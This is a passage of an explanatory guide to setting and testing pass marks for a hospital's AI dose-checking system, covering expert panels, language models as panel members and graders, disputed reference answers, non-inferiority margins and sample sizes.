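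Discussion does not always make a panel's estimates more accurate. In *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, 324 undergraduates estimated answers that the researchers could check. Averages of separate individuals' estimates were somewhat more accurate than the estimates of groups whose members exchanged spoken or written feedback. Discussion can also affect later work. *Effect of Group Performance on Subsequent Individual Performance* reports that people who had reached a consensus on one set of judgements later used more similar strategies on a related set, even when working alone. Estimates made after a joint practice session may therefore be less independent than they look, and their calculated standard error may be too small.

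Closer agreement is also a poor sign of a better mark. *Insights into the Angoff method* simulated 4,900 panels and compared their marks with a true mark built into the simulation. Agreement within a panel explained only 5.1% of the variation in how close its mark came to the true one. Panels that mixed experts and non-experts came closest. The simulation assumed, rather than tested, that experts are stricter and have more influence over colleagues. If that is right, a hospital that fills its panel with senior pharmacists risks setting a mark that is too strict.

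Discussion lets panel members share facts their colleagues may not know, such as that the ward's software already blocks a certain overdose. To limit the pressure to agree with others, especially senior members, the hospital can collect written estimates before the discussion, ask junior members to speak first, and collect revised estimates privately afterwards.

Medians and trimmed means (averages that leave out the highest and lowest marks) protect the result from one eccentric member, but a median is less precise than a mean. MacCann and Stanley put its standard error about 25% higher, so the ten members with a standard error of 1.9 points would have one of about 2.4. For Kassab and colleagues' panel, the mean is 69.1%, the trimmed mean is 68.9%, and the median is 67.2%. Excluding the three strict lecturers as outliers would lower the mark to 64.9%. Since the method can move the mark by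 four points, the hospital should choose it before seeing any estimates. Zieky and Perie add that members should know about trimming in advance, or those with extreme marks may suspect discrimination.

When the disagreement is about harm, the panel should report a range. The split panel would report both marks, the reasons for each, and the number of missed overdoses that members expect under each. The hospital's board, or a public authority if the mark will apply to many hospitals, would then choose a mark and publish its reasons. As with any pass mark, it should do this before it knows how the AI scored.

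### Language models as panel members

Panels are expensive, and language models can produce Angoff estimates in minutes. Kassab and colleagues compared their ten lecturers with five models: versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. Each model received the questions with correct answers, the training slides and the students' previous grades, and estimated what percentage of borderline students would answer each question correctly. The researchers ran each model once and averaged the results.

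| | Ten lecturers | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| Range of individual marks | 59.2–81.2% | 66.2–72.2% |
| Variance between members (squared percentage points) | 52.6 | 7.1 |
| Standard error of the mark | 2.33 points | 1.28 points |
| Correlation with the questions' real difficulty | 0.437 | 0.552 |

After the researchers made an equal allowance for measurement error in both pass marks, the same 52 of 73 students passed under each. This is a good result for the models, which date from winter 2025–26, and newer ones may do better.

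The higher correlation is some evidence that the models judged the difficulty of individual questions better, though the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. They also measured difficulty for all the students rather than for borderline students alone. The correlation can't show whether the pass mark is at the right level, because it would have been the same if every estimate had been 10 points higher.

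The lower variance is even weaker evidence. If all five models had learned from similar textbooks to expect 5 points too much of a borderline student, their average would be 5 points too high and their standard error would still be 1.28. Kassab and colleagues suggest that similar training data and designs may explain some of the agreement. The models also didn't describe the same borderline student. DeepSeek defined the student by grades near the pass threshold, while MedGemma described no student at all and lowered its estimates as questions got harder.

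Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the problem with simulated data on language models that score written requests. One model with one prompt looked highly reliable when it scored the same answers repeatedly (about 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but the figure fell to 0.74 once the calculation allowed for other models and prompt wordings. Kishore also built in a bias towards long answers. The usual checks of reliability and of agreement with human raters did not detect it, and only a direct comparison of scores with length showed it. A hospital using models on its panel would need similar checks for likely biases, such as predicting that borderline pharmacists will find a case easy because it is easy for software.

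Someone must also be able to answer for the mark if a patient dies of an overdose that an approved system missed. A pharmacist from the panel can tell an inquiry what borderline colleagues do on a ward and why the panel thought the mark was safe. A language model can generate reasons on request, but it has no professional licence to lose, and its developer may have replaced it by then. The record of which model was used may also be unclear, since Kassab and colleagues' paper gives the GPT model's version as 5.2 in some places and 5.4 in others. The hospital's managers would be responsible for a mark whose reasoning they couldn't properly question.

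Kassab and colleagues recommend using models to assist human judges, not to replace them. The hospital's panel could, for example, rediscuss prescriptions on which its estimates differ sharply from the models'. Members should see the models' figures only after writing down their own, because the judges in the 2009 experiment by Clauser and colleagues moved their estimates towards false data as well as true.

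## Handle disagreement about the right answer

Experts who agree on a pass mark can still disagree about individual cases. If one pharmacist calls a dose dangerous and another calls it safe, the hospital has to choose a reference answer before it can count anyone's errors. If it chooses wrongly, it will count correct answers as errors and accept answers that make the same mistake, which affects both the pharmacists' error rate and the AI's.

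### What wrong reference answers do to error rates

Suppose every case has a true yes-or-no answer, each expert gives it 90% of the time, and the experts' errors are independent. If the hospital uses one expert's answers as the reference, a perfect AI will appear to err in 10% of cases. A second expert will appear to err in 18%, because the two experts disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

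If three experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so a perfect AI would be marked wrong in only 2.8% of cases.

If a checker errs at rate e and the reference errs independently at rate r, the checker's apparent error rate is e + r − 2er. Suppose the reference is one expert who errs in 10% of cases. An AI with a true error rate of 4% then appears to err in 13.2% of cases, and pharmacists with a true rate of 6% appear to err in 14.8%. The AI makes a third fewer errors than the pharmacists but appears to make only about a tenth fewer. If the pass mark were an apparent error rate of at most 3%, even a perfect AI would fail, while one that copied the expert's mistakes would pass.

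The distortion is worse when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the reference expert mislabels only 1% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. The expert will correctly label 99 prescriptions as dangerous and wrongly label 99 safe ones as dangerous. A perfect AI will flag only half of these 198, so it will appear to miss half of the dangerous doses. The hospital should therefore have other experts recheck every prescription that the reference calls dangerous, along with a random sample of the rest. Rechecking only the cases where the AI disagrees with the reference would favour the AI, because nobody would recheck the cases where both were wrong.

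Experts' errors are correlated. If all three experts on a panel learned the same outdated dose limit, their majority answer will be wrong on every question that depends on it, and an AI trained on the same textbooks will be marked correct for repeating the mistake.

### Leave each person out of the consensus used to score that person

If three experts set the reference answer to a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is independently right 90% of the time, each panel member agrees with the reference answer in 91% of cases. A member is outvoted only when the other two are both right and the member is wrong (0.1 × 0.81), or the reverse (0.9 × 0.01). An equally good expert from outside the panel agrees in 87.8% of cases (0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028). The outsider appears to make about a third more errors, but only because they had no vote. The AI has no vote either, so comparing it with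 panel members is unfair.

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had three specialists each diagnose 240 biopsies and then settle their disagreements. The specialists' first diagnoses matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time, while those of 115 other pathologists matched it 75.3% of the time.

The specialists were internationally known, so skill probably explains some of the gap. But they had been unanimous on only 180 of the 240 cases. At best, one of the three possible pairs agreed on each of the other 60, so the average agreement between two specialists was at most 83%. The 90.3% therefore partly reflects their influence on the consensus.

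The remedy is to score each expert against only the other experts, and the AI against that same group. Dolphin and Knowles (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, using three inexpensive models and 78 cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed from patients' photographs. They held out each dermatologist in turn and graded that person and the models against the other two, allowing each the same number of diagnoses.

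On the strictest measure, a first-choice diagnosis had to match the top choice of the two peers combined. The best model did this 29.1% of the time and the dermatologists 28.6%. On the loosest, sharing any diagnosis with either peer was enough, and the model scored 68.4% against the dermatologists' 74.4%. Gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, because the comparison used only 78 of 318 cases. The public data did not record which dermatologist had made which diagnosis, and Dolphin and Knowles could work this out only for those 78, which left a sample that was harder than average.

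Leaving an expert out makes the reference answer less reliable, and if there are three experts, the remaining two may disagree. The hospital can then give half credit for matching either one, as long as it applies the same rule to people and AI.

### Disputed cases can make a weak AI look expert

If dermatologists agree with their peers only 29% of the time, an AI that matches their performance has not achieved much. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. When five doctors split three to two, a similar sixth doctor has about a 60% chance of siding with the majority. A coin toss has a 50% chance, so a test made up of such cases can hardly distinguish an expert from someone who is guessing.

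They showed this with 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists supplied the human baseline. The table gives two models' accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Split among the five | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
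| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The radiologists' lead falls from 26 points on the undisputed X-rays to between 5 and 7 on the most disputed ones. On the F1 score, which combines the share of devices found with the share of alarms that were correct, their 22-point lead disappears.

An overall score can hide such a gap. Overall, Gemini 3's F1 score for enlarged hearts was only 2 points below the radiologists', but on undisputed X-rays it was 35 points below. The 35-point gap is uncertain because only about six of the 162 undisputed X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

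Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the human raters agreed. For the dose checker, errors on prescriptions that every pharmacist judged the same way are the most informative, because the reference answer is least likely to be wrong. The hospital should still report the disputed cases, since the AI will have to handle such cases on the ward.

### Getting a better reference answer

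Patients' later outcomes can settle some disputes. For example, a blood test may show that a dose was too high. But a good outcome does not prove that the prescription was safe, because a nurse may have stopped the dose, and many patients are unharmed by a dangerous dose.

An outcome may also measure something other than what the experts disagreed about. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies whose local reviewers could not agree whether the cells were atypical (abnormal but not cancerous). In all ten cases, the tissue doctors later removed was benign and the next mammogram was normal. These outcomes don't show which reviewers had described the original cells correctly.

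Another remedy is adjudication, in which experts discuss a disputed case or someone else rules on it. In Elmore and colleagues' study, the three specialists first recorded their diagnoses independently. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how they then re-examined disputed slides at a shared microscope, with a facilitator, until they all agreed. Discussion can bring out an overlooked fact or let a confident colleague prevail, as it can on a pass-mark panel.

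Elangovan and colleagues advise treating an adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might rule differently. The breast biopsies suggest this concern is real. On 17 of the 60 cases the specialists had disagreed on, their consensus differed from the most common diagnosis among the other pathologists.

#### Estimating each expert's reliability

A hospital can also give more weight to its more reliable experts, even if nobody knows the true answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each expert's error rates in that case. A typical calculation starts by treating the majority's answers as provisionally correct and estimating each expert's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each case, and repeats the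 two steps until the figures stop changing.

Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time calls a dose dangerous, and two who are right 70% of the time call it safe. If half of the test cases are dangerous, the probability that this one is dangerous is 78%:

0.95 × 0.3² / (0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 0.7²) ≈ 0.78

The better expert outweighs the other two. But if only 1% of cases are dangerous, the same three answers give a probability of about 3%. The result therefore depends heavily on how common dangerous cases are, which the method also estimates from the data.

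The basic model assumes that experts err independently. If two pharmacists follow the same wrong rule, the calculation will count their agreement as evidence that they are reliable and may give less weight to the colleague who is right. The hospital should check the weights against some cases whose answers it knows.

### Scoring against the full spread of answers

The hospital can keep all the answers instead of choosing one. This matters most for an AI that gives probabilities. Suppose three of five pharmacists call a dose dangerous, while one AI puts the probability of danger at 60% and another at 99%. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the answer (1 for dangerous, 0 for safe), so lower is better.

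| Reference | AI that gives 60% | AI that gives 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer only | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Average over all five answers | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Scoring against the majority answer rewards overconfident AI models over those that express realistic uncertainty, a bias that *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns of. However, the spread of expert answers is only as good as the experts, and if five of them answer in a hurry, the spread will reflect their haste more than the case.

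#### Testing whether an AI can stand in for an expert

Another approach tests whether the AI's answers agree with the experts' answers as well as an expert's do. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) traces the idea to a 1997 paper on software that outlines objects in images. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns it into a formal procedure for comparing an AI with people who label data (annotators). The procedure needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

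The tester leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, case by case, whether that person or the AI is closer to the other annotators' answers. A tie counts as a win for both. The AI beats the annotator if its share of wins is significantly larger than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the AI's lower cost. With an allowance of 10 points, an AI that wins 85% of cases beats an annotator who wins 90%, provided the test has enough cases. An AI that beats at least half of the annotators passes, although Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter rule when the stakes are high. The allowance is a kind of non-inferiority margin, so a hospital would have to justify it by the risk to patients as well as the savings.

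This procedure doesn't suit data in which different people labelled different cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) handles such data by repeatedly drawing a few human answers to each case, replacing one with the AI's, and measuring how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. If the agreement score is 0.60 with people alone, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it must stay above 0.56 with the AI included. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. That rose to 95 when each model used its best prompting method, though choosing the best of several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

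Neither test shows that the AI is right. An AI that shares the experts' mistakes will do better on both than one that is right where the experts are all wrong. Omar and colleagues also note that an AI can pass while contradicting a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing each group separately when their views matter. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement for the AI to preserve.

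### When more than one answer is acceptable

Most of these remedies assume that disagreement is noise around one right answer. The hospital can check this by repeating some earlier cases, unannounced, in a later batch. If pharmacists contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more answers will help.

If pharmacists are each consistent but still disagree after seeing the same facts, they may be applying different rules or values. Some of those rules may be wrong, such as an outdated dose limit. But two pharmacists may also differ over how much morphine to allow a dying patient, because one gives more weight to relieving pain and the other to the risk to breathing. If each accepts the other's answer as sound practice, the case has two acceptable answers.

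For such a case, the hospital should count an error only when a person or AI gives an answer outside the acceptable set. Experts should agree on the set before they see the AI's answers. They should not include an answer merely because one of them gave it, since one pharmacist's mistake would then excuse the same mistake by the AI.

#### Psychiatrists and chatbots

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines a task where experts may hold different but defensible standards. Stanford publicised the research in July 2026 in *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising and discussing eight five-point scales, then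 used them to rate all 360 answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 and was 0.269 overall. The usual minimum for even "fair" agreement is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

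They agreed least about whether the chatbot made its limits clear. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for these ratings, and chance would produce zero. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while another gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. Interviews showed that they differed because the stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

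Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither standard. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies, and that neither averaging nor further discussion would resolve them. The evidence for this is convincing on this scale, but a tester could remove much of the disagreement by asking a factual question, such as whether the answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI. Whoever is responsible for the chatbot could then decide whether to require that statement.

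The evidence is weaker for the other scales. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have given the same answer a different score. The paper is also inconsistent about the two scales for potential harm. Its methods section gives 5 as the best score on every scale, but in its results, higher scores mean more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest on the other scales gave the highest scores on both harm scales, and so rated the answers either the most dangerous or the safest, depending on which section is right.

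Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, but Stanford reports that more than 100 others polled at a conference were also split almost evenly, though it gives no detailed figures.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that testers report agreement for each scale, ask experts to state their approach before they start, and send the most disputed kinds of case to a person. Testers who use only one expert can't report agreement. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), one psychologist, also a coauthor, reviewed 100 AI answers and found no unsafe information. The study therefore doesn't show whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

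### Language models as graders

Testers increasingly use language models to grade written answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit of 12 models as essay graders. Each model graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, scoring each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The models' scores correlated with human scores about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56, but the models differed greatly in severity. On average, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human graders, and the most severe scored them 189 points below. As with the models' Angoff estimates, correlation doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. If one severe grader scores both people and an AI, comparing them may still be fair, but a fixed pass mark becomes meaningless.

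Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 with Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the severe models, and then corrected the model's scores using their average difference from human scores on 100 essays.

| Share of all essays | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed | 56% | 10% |
| Wrongly passed | 1% | 16% |
| Total on the wrong side of the mark | 57% | 26% |

The correction more than halved the errors, but it also produced many more false passes. If a false pass did 20 times as much harm as a false fail, as the hospital judged for its dose checker, the weighted harm per 100 essays would rise from 76 to 330. A hospital with those weights should choose a correction that limits false passes, even if it leaves more errors in total.

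These pass-mark results were exploratory, since Sunkavalli had not planned the analysis before collecting the data. Some of the remaining 26% may also be errors in the human scores, because the dataset has only one score for each essay and does not identify the grader. A second set of essays, in English, had scores from two trained people. With one person's scores as the reference and no correction, the models wrongly failed 11% to 86% of essays, while the other person wrongly failed 4%.

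Asking a model to grade the same essay repeatedly made its scores more stable but did not make them as accurate as human scores. Updating the model could also make it grade more harshly or more leniently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had, so pupils at a school that switched versions would have appeared to get much worse. Regrading the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest, a difference of 19 points, took about 100 essays. A hospital that uses a model as a grader should keep a set of answers that people have scored, and have the model regrade them whenever it is updated or replaced.

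## Test whether the AI meets the mark

Suppose the hospital's pass mark is a 3% error rate. The AI checks 500 prescriptions and gets 12 wrong, or 2.4%. That is below the mark, but a different 500 prescriptions would have given a different figure. An AI with a true error rate of 4% would make 15 errors or fewer, and so appear to meet the mark, about 15% of the time. An AI with a true error rate of exactly 3% would appear to meet it more than half the time.

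The hospital should therefore compare the mark with a confidence bound, the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. For 12 errors in 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 4.2%. The upper end is above the 3% mark, so the result does not yet show that the AI meets it. With 120 errors in 5,000 cases, the observed rate would still be 2.4%, but the upper end would be 2.9% and the AI would pass.

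Under this rule, an AI that is exactly at the mark passes no more than 2.5% of the time. The share of bad systems among those that pass can be higher. Suppose vendors offer 80 systems that are just short of good enough and 20 that are good. If the test passes 2.5% of the first group and 80% of the second, 2 bad systems and 16 good ones pass. About 11% of the passes are then mistakes, more than twice the 5% limit on doubt that the hospital set earlier. A hospital that expects mostly weak candidates needs a stricter bound.

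### Better, no worse, or good enough

The hospital may want to show that the AI makes fewer errors than its pharmacists, that it makes at most slightly more, or that it meets a fixed mark regardless of how the pharmacists perform. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains how to test the first two claims with a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two treatments. Here, the difference is the AI's error rate minus the pharmacists'. The AI is better if the whole interval is below zero, and non-inferior if the whole interval is below the margin. For a fixed mark, only the interval for the AI's error rate matters.

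The table shows four possible results with a margin of 1 percentage point.

| Difference in points (95% interval) | Better than the pharmacists? | No worse by more than 1 point? |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (−2.2 to −0.8) | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) | No, it is worse | Yes |
| 0.0 (−6.0 to 6.0) | Not shown | Not shown |

The AI with a difference of 0.6 points is almost certainly worse than the pharmacists, but it is non-inferior because the hospital decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 1 point.

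A vendor could describe both the 0.2-point and the 0.0-point results as "no significant difference", which means only that the interval includes zero. The hospital would get the 0.0 result if the AI and the pharmacists each made 5 errors in 100 cases, but the AI's true error rate could still be several points higher than theirs, and both rates could be above the mark. So that finding supports none of the three claims, and a vendor is more likely to be able to report it after testing fewer cases.

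Some formal tests have the same flaw. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborn babies, describes a test that compares two confidence intervals. The first is for how well the AI agrees with the human raters' consensus, and the second is for how well the raters agree with each other. The AI passes if the intervals overlap at all, which is more likely with less data.

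Careless testing also makes non-inferiority easier to show. The European Medicines Agency warns that a poorly run trial can make treatments look more alike than they are. Random errors in the reference answers have this effect, as does padding the test with easy cases. Suppose the AI gets 20% of hard prescriptions wrong, pharmacists get 10% of them wrong, and neither makes mistakes on easy ones. The gap between their overall error rates is 2 percentage points if 20% of the test cases are hard, but only 0.5 points if 5% are.

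### How many cases a margin requires

Suppose the AI and the pharmacists both have a true error rate of 5%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of showing that the AI is non-inferior. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. If the AI and the pharmacists check separate prescriptions, each group needs this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / margin²

The 1.96 sets a 2.5% limit on the risk of passing an AI that is worse than the pharmacists by the full margin, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. A margin of 1 point (0.01) requires about 7,450 prescriptions per group, while a margin of 3 points requires only about 830. If the hospital tests 7,450 in each group and finds error rates of 5.2% for the AI and 5.0% for the pharmacists, the interval is the −0.5 to 0.9 shown in the table, and the AI passes.

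The hospital can save effort by testing the AI and the pharmacists on the same prescriptions. If half of the AI's errors are on prescriptions that the pharmacists also get wrong, about 3,920 prescriptions are enough for a margin of 1 point. The test also needs fewer prescriptions if the AI is more accurate. The hospital would need about 1,690 in each group if it gave the AI and the pharmacists separate prescriptions and the AI's true error rate were 4%.

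### How to justify a margin, and how people abuse it

Given these numbers, testers are tempted to choose a margin that is feasible to test. The European Medicines Agency says it is not good practice to "define an arbitrary achievable margin". If no feasible trial can rule out an important shortfall, the researchers should say so. The agency wants them to fix the margin before the trial, base it on outcomes that matter to patients, and consult experts or patient representatives. It does not let them widen the margin on the assumption that the new treatment will have other advantages, so a hospital could not justify a wider margin by expecting the AI to be cheaper.

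The managers can make the margin concrete by multiplying it by the workload. If the hospital checks 100,000 prescriptions a year, a margin of 1 point allows up to 1,000 extra errors and a margin of 3 points allows up to 3,000. The managers can then ask how many of those errors would reach a patient.

The margin should also be small enough that the AI is still better than no check at all. Suppose past studies show that pharmacists' checks protect 10 to 16 of every 10,000 patients from harm. By the agency's arithmetic, a margin of 4 per 10,000 would preserve at least 60% of that benefit, since (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. The agency adds that preserving a share of the benefit does not make the loss acceptable, so the hospital would still have to justify up to four more injuries per 10,000 patients.

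Medical researchers often omit the reasons for their margins. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% stated the margin but only 45% justified it. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) found a justification in 62 of 114 trials. Another 24 had published documents that should have included one but didn't. Researchers had consulted clinicians in 30 of the 62 trials and patients in 20.

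Totton and colleagues found a median margin of 8 points in trials that compared percentages. That may be reasonable for a treatment that fails 40% of patients, but if pharmacists err in 5% of cases, it would allow an AI to err in almost 13%. Margins therefore do not transfer well from one field to another. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of an AI model, puts its margin in context by citing a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, which allowed a margin of 8 points. Doctors may accept a small loss of effectiveness to slow the spread of antibiotic resistance, but that reason does not apply to an AI's error rate.

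*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) is more open about how it chose its margin. It compares AI methods using a margin of 2 points, the smallest difference its comparisons could show, and advises users to choose a smaller one if mistakes would have serious consequences for them. The 2-point margin is still based on what the test could detect rather than on how much harm the errors would do.

A hospital can also exceed its margin by comparing each new version of the AI only with the previous one. If it allows each version to be 1 point worse than the last, the fifth could be 5 points worse than the pharmacists. The hospital should compare every version with the original human baseline.

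### When the AI has made no errors

An AI that makes no errors in 300 cases could still have a true error rate of 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper 95% bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had yet to see a disastrous complication, and gave it for samples of more than 30. The rule accepts a 5% risk that the bound is too low, and the stricter 2.5% used above would raise the bound to about 3.7/n.

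The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug safety. If only 30 of the 300 prescriptions were for children, the AI could still be wrong about one child in ten.

The more errors an AI makes during the test, the more cases the test needs. To show that an AI's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a test needs 3,000 cases if the AI makes no errors, about 4,740 if it makes one and about 6,300 if it makes two.

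The hospital's example of a clear tolerance was no more than one missed tenfold overdose per 100,000 prescriptions. To show directly that it meets this tolerance, the AI would have to check 300,000 prescriptions without missing a tenfold overdose. Testing it only on overdoses would be much quicker. If 1 prescription in 1,000 contains a tenfold overdose, the tolerance amounts to missing 1 overdose in 100, so the AI would have to check only 300 overdoses without missing any. This works only if the 1 in 1,000 figure is right and the test overdoses are as hard to spot as those on the ward.

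#### Deaths on the road

Testers of self-driving cars can't use this shortcut for deaths, because they can't collect 300 real fatal crashes and see whether the car avoids them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far the cars would have to drive instead. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3.0 / 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

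By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the required 275 million. That requirement assumes nobody died. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries, with a rate 95% below that of human drivers, so they don't show whether anyone died. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

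Proving that the cars are better takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a true death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would need to drive more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement with 95% confidence. For reported injuries, which are far more common, the figure is 161 million miles. Waymo has therefore driven enough to answer questions about injuries that it can't yet answer about deaths.

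RAND's calculations also treat the human death rate as exactly known and constant, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The national figure covers motorcycles, lorries and motorway driving. Leaving out motorcycle deaths would lower the human rate and increase the distance required.

### Moving the mark by its standard error

Testers can allow for chance by using a confidence bound or by moving the mark by one or more standard errors. On a test of 1,000 prescriptions with a mark of 3%, the standard error of the AI's result is about 0.54 percentage points (√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000)), or roughly five errors. The table compares the results of different rules for a good AI with a true error rate of 2% and a bad one with a true error rate of 4%. The last column gives the total expected harm from testing one of each, counting a false fail as 1 and a false pass as 20.

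| Rule | Most errors allowed | Good AI fails | Bad AI passes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error more lenient | 35 | 0.1% | 24% | 4.8 |
| At the mark | 30 | 1% | 6% | 1.2 |
| One standard error stricter | 24 | 15% | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Two standard errors stricter | 19 | 53% | Under 0.1% | 0.5 |

Giving the AI the benefit of the doubt, as examiners often do for students, would pass nearly a quarter of the bad systems. With the hospital's weights, the least harmful of these rules sets the cutoff one standard error stricter than the mark. The strictest rule, which is the same as requiring the whole 95% interval to be below 3%, rejects more than half of the good systems.

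A bigger test would ease this trade-off. With 5,000 prescriptions, a hospital using the confidence bound would reject fewer than 1% of good systems and still stop nearly all the bad ones. A hospital that can't test that many has to decide which mistake it would rather risk, and it can base that decision on its severity weights. Zieky and Perie observe that if passing unfit students did no harm, the best strategy would be to pass everyone. Likewise, if a hospital saw no harm in rejecting good systems, it could reject every system without testing.

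The people who run the hospital should consider the panel's own standard error when they adopt the mark. Once they have chosen 3%, the possibility that another panel would have chosen 4% doesn't make the AI's result any less certain.

### Treating both people and cases as samples

When the hospital compares the AI with several pharmacists, chance affects which pharmacists took part as well as which prescriptions they checked. Radiologists face the same problem when they compare scanning methods, and their statisticians developed multi-reader, multi-case analysis to deal with it. In simplified form, the variance of the pharmacists' average error rate is:

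variance = (variation between people / number of people) + (variation between cases / number of cases) + (remaining variation / number of readings)

Adding cases does not reduce the first term. To have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 1 point, the hospital needs a standard error of about 0.36 points (1 / 2.8). The error rates of the ten pharmacists described earlier, nine at 3% and one at 23%, have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the ten were a sample from a larger workforce that varied as much, the hospital would need more than 300 pharmacists, however many prescriptions each one checked. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, about eight would be enough.

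The first term drops out if those ten are the hospital's entire staff, but not if a vendor claims that the AI matches "pharmacists" in general.

*CrownGen* (2025) treated only the cases as a sample. Readers scored dental crowns designed with and without AI, and their scores were averaged for each of 26 cases before the two methods were compared. The confidence interval therefore accounts for the choice of cases but not for how the result might differ with other dentists as readers.

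*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) planned for both. The study tested whether a model could replace people who judge the quality of magnetic resonance images. With a margin of 10 points and an expected difference of 5.3, the researchers calculated that they needed four readers and at least 640 cases, with one reader per case.

The hospital can estimate the combined uncertainty by resampling. A computer draws ten pharmacists at random from the ten who took part, allowing repeats, does the same with the prescriptions, and recalculates the gap between the AI and the pharmacists. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an approximate interval. With only a few pharmacists, the interval will probably be too narrow, because a sample of ten may not include the best or worst pharmacists in the workforce.

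### Repeated runs

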